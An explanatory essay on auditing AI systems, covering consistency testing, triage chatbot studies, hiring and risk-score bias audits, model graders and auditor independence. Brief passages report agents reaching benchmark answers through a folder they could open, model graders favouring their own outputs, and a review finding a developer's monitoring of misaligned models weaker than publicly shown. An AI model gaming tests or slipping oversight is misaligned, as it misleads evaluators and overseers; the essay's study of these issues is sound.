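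*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways companies can fall short of these duties. A company may have no accuracy metric, or one that doesn't suit the type of system. It may measure accuracy without setting an absolute minimum, and on the paper's reading "better than baseline" is not enough. If its system classifies or ranks cases, the company may have tested it only in the laboratory.

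An auditor can check these points fairly easily, but it is harder to show that a threshold is appropriate. A vendor could set a minimum of 80% on a weak rubric before testing, reach 85% and keep tidy records. The auditor would have to argue that the rubric or the minimum was wrong for emergency triage, and the articles provide no figure to support that argument.

### What would show that a criterion stands for quality

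In drug trials, researchers used to judge many drugs by surrogate endpoints, such as the level of a substance in the blood. Kaul and Khurshid describe the shift in the 1990s towards outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths from heart disease. A rubric criterion is also a surrogate, and it is useful if meeting it leads to better results for patients.

The clinic could begin by using past conversations to compare patients who received replies that met a criterion with patients who received replies that did not. Suppose 10% of the first group and 15% of the second waited too long for care. That difference would be encouraging, but it may arise because the criterion is easier to meet when patients have straightforward complaints.

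The clinic could deal with this by randomly assigning patients to two versions of the chatbot that differ only in whether they explain the reason for their advice, and recording how many patients follow the advice. If the explanations made no difference, the clinic should stop awarding points for them as a sign of better triage, though it might still value them as a courtesy.

Nobody could ethically test the instruction to go to hospital during a severe asthma attack by withholding it from some patients. The case for that criterion has to come from existing evidence that hospital treatment helps such patients. The clinic can still test the wording, for example by randomly assigning patients to one of two clear versions of the instruction and comparing how many arrive at hospital and how soon.

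## Testing whether outputs are consistent

A chatbot can meet a criterion on one run and miss it on the next. It might send a wheezing patient to hospital on Monday, then tell someone with the same symptoms on Tuesday to wait two days. A test that runs each case once records only one of those answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this effect in tests of AI agents. A model's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the evaluator used.

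### Five ways to repeat a test

The simplest test is to send the same message several times, with every setting fixed and a new conversation each time so that the chatbot can't see its earlier answers. A handful of runs will miss many faults. A chatbot that gets a case wrong 10% of the time will still get it right in all five runs of a five-run test 59% of the time.

A rewording test uses several messages with the same meaning, such as "my inhaler isn't helping" and "I've used my puffer and I'm still wheezing". Someone has to check that the meaning is the same. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 60 vignettes in a patient's voice, a physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them. The auditor should also repeat the original wording, because some of the difference in outputs will be ordinary variation between runs.

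To test whether irrelevant details affect the output, the auditor adds or changes a fact that should make no difference, such as the patient's job. Doctors should first agree that the fact is irrelevant to the advice being tested. Not having a car, for example, might change how a patient should get to hospital but not whether they should go. Changing the patient's race or sex in the same way tests for bias.

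To check consistency across sites, the auditor runs the same cases through each clinic's own installation. When the comparison is between languages, a bilingual clinician checks the translated cases before the auditor runs them. Some answers should differ, such as the emergency number, so the auditor compares only the parts that should match.

To test a new version, the auditor runs a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and compares the results case by case. If both get 450 of 500 right, but the update fixed 20 cases and broke 20 others, the score stays the same even though 20 kinds of message now get worse advice. If the vendor doesn't announce its updates, the auditor can test on a schedule. *GardenBench* (2026) sends the same prompts to the same models at the same time every day, for less than $50 per run. Regular testing would suit ChatGPT Health, since OpenAI told Pulse, a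 British magazine for doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

### From repeated runs to a score

All the common measures start from *p*, the share of runs in which the system gets a particular case right.

If each run has probability *p* of being right, the chance that two independent runs agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For triage, an auditor should also check whether the chatbot chose the same level both times, because two wrong answers can differ from each other.

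If a system succeeds on a case with probability *p*, the variance within that case is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails. The variance between cases measures how much *p* differs from one case to the next. The average variance within cases and the variance between them add up to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy. The share of this total that lies between cases is the intraclass correlation. A share near 1 means that repeated runs of the same case nearly always give the same result.

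The strictest common measure is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all *k* runs of a task. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to treat every customer correctly. If the auditor knows *p*, the chance of success on a single run, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. If the auditor has only *n* runs with *c* successes, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to pick *k* from all *n* runs. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and that shortcut tends to overestimate.

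### Two chatbots that both average 90%

Suppose one chatbot has a 90% chance of success on every case. Another always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the other 10%.

| Measure | 90% on every case | Always right on 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 82% | 100% |
| Average variance within cases | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between cases | 0 | 0.09 |
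| Right in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Right in at least one of eight runs | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The auditor has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. Raising the overall accuracy of 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both chatbots.

Two medical chatbots that each give bad advice 10% of the time may need different fixes. Suppose one always fails on the same questions and the other fails at random. If the consistent chatbot always fails on asthma, the clinic can send asthma patients straight to a nurse. Asking it the same question several times wouldn't help, because it would repeat its mistake. The erratic chatbot's failures aren't confined to one topic, so the clinic can't redirect patients in the same way, but running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%.

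*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran ten models eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 69% and succeeded in all eight runs on 44% of tasks. That second figure would have been about 5% if the model had had the same 69% chance on every task, and 69% if each task had given the same result every time. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, but its results on some tasks still varied between runs. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both averaged 29%, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none.

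The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test with 25 banking tasks, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts and an Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks in all eight attempts, while Gemini didn't solve any task every time. A bank that checks every result might prefer Gemini, while one that lets the agent act alone should prefer Opus.

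When a system falls short on pass^k, the auditor should find out whether it fails the same prompts every time or gets them right only sometimes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) did this for 18 models on questions that the best of them answered correctly 96–98% of the time. The models fell further short when they had to be right every time across groups of four prompts. On average, about half of that shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

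### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, and measure the four with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark.

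Each model attempted every task five times. Its outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is its success rate on a task. This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic chatbot above would score 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The score for each change is the accuracy after it divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1.

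In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores correspond to two runs of the same task having the same result about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Their scores for handling paraphrased instructions varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96. The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to check.

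With only five runs, a model that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 on average instead of 0, so the metric overstates the consistency of erratic models. The paraphrase score compares averages, so it could be a perfect 1 even if rewording made a model fail 20 tasks it had passed and pass 20 it had failed.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

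*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI agents on diagnosing the causes of faults and found that a stronger model mainly improved consistency. The share of cases solved at least once in three passes rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some passes but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

The two findings may both be right, because the tasks differ and the fault-diagnosis comparison involves only two models. Accuracy also limits how inconsistent a model can be. A model with 50% accuracy can have an outcome consistency of 0, but at 90% it can't score below 0.64, so models must become more consistent as they approach perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence is convincing that measuring accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring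 consistency, but it is weaker as a forecast because stronger models have come out since their tests.

### What the ChatGPT Health test showed about consistency

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of two races, two sexes, the presence or absence of an obstacle to getting care, and the presence or absence of a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and some of these errors were more consistent than others. When a patient with asthma gave only his symptoms, it recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 responses, which was consistent but wrong according to the answer key. When a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis gave only symptoms, it recommended the emergency department in all 16 responses. When the message added blood results that confirmed the danger, it under-triaged the patient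 in five of 16 responses. A clinic could handle the asthma error by sending those patients to a nurse, but it would have trouble predicting which patients with ketoacidosis would get the wrong advice.

The design can't show what caused those five errors. The researchers sent each of the 960 messages only once, so a different answer could be due to the changed detail or to chance. Sending each message five times would have helped to separate the two.

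Averages across many vignettes are more informative than single ones. In cases where the answer key accepted two adjacent levels of urgency, the misleading remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that occurred with the remark stayed within the accepted range. In cases with only one right answer, the remark had no significant effect. Obstacles to care, such as a lack of insurance, had no significant effect in either group of cases.

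### The replication and its reversal

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies to find out how much of the emergency result came from the test format. The original prompt required the model to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions.

In one study, five models triaged 17 new scenarios. They scored 63.6% under the original restrictions and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. An earlier version of the paper, based on this study alone, concluded that the format was causing the failures.

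The other study, which re-ran the original 60 vignettes on six models, reversed the result: patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 3.1 points below the original prompt. This study varied the wording and the answer format separately:

| Message | Answer | Correct, all vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
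| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. First, the 17 scenarios were new, and some of the patient-style messages left out measurements, whereas the later rewrites kept every fact. Second, the earlier study changed several things at once, including the instructions and the answer format. Third, graders have to convert free-text answers into letters. In the later study, the models often gave conditional advice, such as to be seen today and go to the emergency department if a glucose reading is high. Two LLM graders scored this advice by its main recommendation, as C (24 to 48 hours) instead of D (emergency). They gave a C to every emergency answer they marked as under-triaged.

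The answer format can make a large difference to the failure rate on emergencies. With the same six models and four cases, that rate ranged from 17% to 50% across the four formats, while overall accuracy varied by less than six points. It is still unknown how much of the original 52% came from the format. The original format produced the lowest rate of the four in these models, so requiring a letter as the answer can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures. The replication also used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had made one error on those four messages. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the advice may have changed as well as its score.

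Part of the disagreement is about the answer key. The physician who checked a sample of the free-text answers considered same-day care appropriate and safe for the asthma patient who reported only symptoms. This judgment was one doctor's view of one answer, but asthma accounted for 28 of the original 33 errors.

The rates differ again for other cases and newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These figures are rough because each model gave only 50 responses to high-risk cases.

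### How a consistency audit can produce a false finding

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether benchmark scores stay the same when an edit changes only the surface of a question, and change when the edit alters its meaning. *Auditing the Audit* describes five faults they found in their own work, each of which produced numbers that looked plausible.

When testers edit a question to check consistency, the edit may never reach the model. Li and colleagues changed the labels on answer options, but their scoring program built its prompts in a separate file that they hadn't updated. As a result, every "edited" question on two benchmarks was identical to the original. A clinic whose test had this fault would send its chatbot the same message twice and wrongly conclude that it handles rewording perfectly.

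The software that extracts answers from a model's replies may miss some of them. Li and colleagues' program could find an answer in only 44% of one model's replies on a test of truthfulness, and it marked the rest wrong. If rewording a question made the chatbot write "go to A&E" instead of "go to the emergency department", a program that recognised only the second phrase would record an inconsistency even though the advice was the same.

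The scoring program may not follow the benchmark's rules. On a test of stereotypes, the program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice, so a model's score of 0.99 wrongly looked like excellent fairness. In another case, the program looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the program recorded the same default answer, and surface edits appeared to have no effect at all. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing an earlier one.

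An auditor may get the margin of error wrong by treating the original and edited questions as unrelated samples instead of comparing them item by item. Li and colleagues have less evidence for this fault than for the others because they did not run a controlled comparison of the two methods.

The metric may also reward the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues used a ratio that rises when a model responds more to changes of meaning than to surface edits. On a bias benchmark, however, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different group. One model's answers never changed, but it scored 34% on questions with three options, close to guessing. The ratio could not show whether the model was fair or the benchmark was broken.

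Li and colleagues propose six checks, including that edits reach the scorer, that the original score is clearly better than guessing, and that the auditors inspect raw outputs after each repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The study covers two small models and one team's code, so it shows that these faults happen but not how common they are. Its most useful recommendation is that auditors publish a log of every fault, with the wrong number it produced and how much the repair changed that number.

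The Princeton team has published something close to such a log. Its original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Four outside readers were able to spot the error because the team had published its method. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, reported scores from 30% to 75%. The corrected range is higher, although newer models also contributed to the increase. The team found that agents could also reach the answers to GAIA tasks, in one case because the answer was in a folder the agent could open.

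### When answers should vary

Some variation is useful. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be poor if it offered the same ideas every time. A triage chatbot can vary its wording as long as the advice stays the same. But it should change its advice when a relevant fact changes, so a consistency test needs some pairs of messages that call for different advice.

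Consistency is harder to judge in borderline cases. If doctors accept both "within 48 hours" and "emergency department", neither answer is an error, but two patients with the same symptoms may still get different care. The clinic could require the more urgent level whenever two are acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent level in 60.8% of its responses to such cases.

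A system can also score high on consistency because it usually fails. The least accurate agent in Princeton's tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. Asking a system how sure it is may not reveal such failures. In the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots barely changed their answers between runs and reported high confidence in 95.6% of rated answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. An auditor should therefore report consistency separately for right and wrong answers.

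### How much inconsistency is acceptable

How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on what happens after a bad answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should be stricter for more autonomous systems, because a person who reviews each answer can catch an odd one. They suggest that in high-stakes work without such review, inconsistency stops mattering only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. This range is their judgement, and they offer no data on harm to support it.

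Verifying that a chatbot very rarely fails in emergencies would take many tests. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of them, an auditor would need to test it on about 3,000 different emergencies, not counting repeated runs of the same one, and see no failures. For 0.001%, the auditor would need about 300,000.

The clinic could set a more practical limit by comparing the chatbot with its nurses. The nurses could triage 200 old messages twice, a few weeks apart and mixed with other messages so that they don't recognise the repeats, while the chatbot triages the same 200 ten times. If the nurses changed the level in 8% of cases and the chatbot in 3%, the clinic would have little reason to reject the chatbot for inconsistency. Doctors would also have to judge how serious the changes were, because a switch between two acceptable levels matters far less than one between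 staying at home and calling an ambulance.

The remaining question is whether inconsistency harms patients beyond the errors it causes. Researchers could rerun a large set of past messages to measure how often the chatbot changes its advice on each, then link the messages to hospital records. If cases with unstable advice led to more delayed care than cases with the same error rate and stable advice, a separate limit on inconsistency would be justified. If they didn't, a limit on serious errors would be enough to protect patients, and the clinic would need a consistency limit only so that patients with the same symptoms get the same advice.

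## Testing whether outputs and grading are objective

A chatbot can be consistent and still biased. Sending it each message ten times tests whether its answers are consistent, but can't reveal whether it treats patients with certain surnames worse. The grader who scores its replies may also be biased, for example towards long answers, and so may an auditor whose next contract depends on the vendor.

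### Changing only the person

In a paired test, the auditor writes two versions of a case that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as a patient's sex or a politician's party. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 500 pairs of CVs, each with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other. The tool treats both CVs alike in 455 pairs, invites only the man in 30, and invites only the woman in 15.

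The 45 mismatches alone are weak evidence that sex affects the tool's decisions, because the tool might also give different results when it processes an identical CV twice. The 30 to 15 split is stronger evidence. If sex made no difference, the mismatches would favour men and women about equally often, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The men's advantage is 15 invitations in 500, or 3 percentage points.

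Because only the name changes, the auditor can attribute any difference in output to it. But a name may also suggest age or social class, so it is safer to use many names for each group. Paired tests also miss indirect effects. A tool that marks down career breaks would treat both versions of a CV alike, even if more women than men among the real applicants have taken one.

Two audits from 2025 show how much the result depends on the set-up. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names and qualifications assigned at random so that the groups were equally qualified on average. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than white men with similar qualifications. The gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

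Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied both the names on the CVs and the instructions that accompanied them. With simple instructions and a warning against bias, the models showed little or no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

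The two audits found effects in the same direction for women but not for Black men. They used different models and instructions, so both may be right. An employer can't safely rely on either and should test its own tool with the instructions it uses.

### Changing only the political side

The same method works for politics. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic (2025) tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair had one request from the left and one from the right, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A model counted as even-handed if it answered both sides with equal depth and helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded the answers.

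| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter much, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 almost tied, but on a separate measure of how often replies acknowledged opposing views, Opus 4.1 scored 46% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%.

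A model can also treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. If one side's request rests on a false claim, a model that writes equally persuasive essays for both sides passes the test but misleads one of its readers. Anthropic also chose the topics, wrote the criteria and supplied the grader for a comparison that included its own products. Two competitors scored higher, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but an outsider would still want to repeat the test with another grader.

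### Comparing rates in live data

An auditor can find indirect effects by comparing outcomes for real groups. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, so the tool fails. To pass, it would have to select at least 24% of the women. An employer whose tool fails can still try to show that the selection method is related to the job.

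The rule doesn't account for chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.14, and selecting three more women would have changed the result from fail to pass. Selection rates of 30% and 25% would pass with a ratio of 0.83 even with 10,000 applicants in each group, when chance could hardly explain the gap.

The answer also depends on which result the auditor counts. The same tool rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, and the ratio of those rates is 0.89. The choice of result matters in triage. If a chatbot correctly handled 97% of emergencies in one group and 90% in another, the ratio of successes would be a comfortable 0.93, but the rate of missed emergencies would be more than three times as high in the second group.

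Neither paired tests nor selection rates show whether a tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. An app that gave everyone a 6 would have no group bias, but it would still be useless. Harvey and colleagues point out that when researchers have no agreed right answer, they often test whether groups get similar outputs or whether repeated runs give the same output, but neither test establishes that the tool measures what it should.

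### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 made this comparison a legal requirement. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

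The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect bias against older or disabled applicants.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or the required notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because many may not use such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, which is the problem the title refers to. The published ratios are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

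Official checks have been weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

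The 17-to-1 gap is evidence about objectivity because two public bodies, neither working for the employers, applied the same law to the same companies and reached very different results.

### How the same outputs can pass and fail

The dispute over COMPAS, a score used in the United States to predict reoffending, began in 2016, when ProPublica analyzed the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, instead looked at the people COMPAS had rated as higher risk. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants in that group reoffended, so a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both.

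Neither side had its sums wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both claims.

A simplified example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 80% of those who will reoffend (its detection rate), and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
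|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. The developer can't remove this gap while keeping the other two rates equal, because they determine it. If *p* is the share of a group that will reoffend, then:

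false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the formula used here. A useful score can have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

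Suppose the developer improved the score for group A until it wrongly flagged only 25 people. Both groups would then have a false-positive rate of 5%, but a flag would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B. A judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B.

Whether the score passes an audit therefore depends on the criterion. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about the false-positive rate, while a judge who has to interpret a flag needs equal precision. In a clinic where half of the older patients who write in and a fifth of the younger ones have emergencies, a chatbot with the same rates would send 20% of the older non-emergency patients to hospital and 5% of the younger ones. The clinic might accept that, since an unnecessary trip usually does less harm than a missed emergency, but an unnecessary night in jail is harder to excuse.

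The base rates may also be wrong, because court records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the data overstate that group's reoffending, and a score can look accurate because it predicts whom the police will arrest.

Harvey and colleagues suggest treating competing measures symmetrically in such cases. The auditor takes each as provisionally true, works out what would follow, and examines how people produced it. They apply this to motion capture, which estimates a skeleton's position from the surface of the body. Nobody can see the bones directly, and a tape measure also has errors, so when motion capture and the tape measure disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. The method shows where the assumptions matter, but someone who needs a verdict still has to choose which measure to trust.

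### Keeping the graders objective

Blinding prevents graders from favouring a product because they know whose it is. The auditor removes names and logos, puts every reply in the same format and shuffles the order. Graders may still recognise a chatbot by its style, so the auditor should ask them to guess which system wrote each reply. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

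Using several graders reduces the effect of one person's carelessness and lets the auditor measure how much the graders agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because graders can often agree by chance. Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 replies. Both accept 82, both reject 2, and each rejects 8 that the other accepts, so they agree on 84%. But each doctor accepted 90 replies, and two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

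Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the doctors had agreed on accepting 42 replies and rejecting 42, with the same 16 disagreements, they would again have agreed on 84%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

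Kappa can look too low when one verdict is rare, so it helps to publish the four counts too. In the first case, the counts show that both doctors rejected only two of the 18 replies that at least one of them rejected, so an auditor who wants to find bad replies can't rely on either doctor alone. On a scale with several levels, such as urgency, a weighted kappa treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

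### When the grader is a model

Biases in a model grader can distort a whole audit, because one model may score every reply. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) documented several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When they showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model did so 24% of the time. Two of the three models they tested usually preferred an answer padded with reworded versions of its own points. Those models are long obsolete, but the tests are easy to run and worth repeating on any new grader. An auditor can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict is the same both times.

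AI graders may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models which were better at recognising their own summaries also rated them more generously. An audit can measure this by comparing a model's scores with those of blinded doctors. Suppose a vendor's model gives the vendor's chatbot 80 points and a rival 74, while the doctors give them 76 and 75. The vendor's chatbot leads by 6 points in the model's grading and by 1 in the doctors', so about 5 points may be favouritism. It ranks first either way, but with a pass mark of 78 it would pass only under the model's grading.

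The evidence on how closely model graders match experts is mixed. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, with physicians who had judged the same replies. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. However, the physicians often disagreed with each other about factual accuracy, which makes this result less reassuring.

Experts and models agreed less when Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025) asked for overall preferences in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*. Agreement was 68% in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If neither side leaned towards one answer, chance would produce 50% agreement, so the kappas would be about 0.36 and 0.28. Newer graders may well do better. The difference between the two studies suggests that a specific criterion is easier to grade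 than a general preference.

In Anthropic's political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1's 94% of the time, while pairs of human graders agreed 85% of the time. The models may have applied the rubric more carefully than people did, or they may have learned similar ideas of neutrality from similar training text. An auditor can't distinguish these explanations from agreement between models alone, and so needs a sample graded blind by politically diverse people.

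### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

An auditor with sound tests and graders may still have a reason to judge the client leniently. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call an auditor internal if it has any contract with the audited company, even if it is a separate firm. The company often selects and pays these auditors, who tend to have better access. External auditors have no contract and choose their own targets, but they struggle to get access and may face retaliation from the company.

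*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) accepts that clients may pay their auditors if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. It lists possible safeguards, including a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. Lam, Lange and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all worked for BABL AI, a company that performs these audits, so they know the practical problems but also have an interest in whether clients may pay. Local Law 144 similarly lets the client choose and pay the auditor, but bars auditors who helped to build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor.

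Even an auditor under contract can have only limited access. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company tests itself and the auditor checks the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Indirect verification is cheaper for a company that already has an internal audit team, but they acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

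The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' reports comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

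This is strong evidence that the arrangement between auditor and client affects the findings, but it does not show which of the changes caused the effect. Random rechecks might also catch less in an AI audit, because a judgement about a chatbot is harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's claim of a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

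Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards, and they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful and impartial reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

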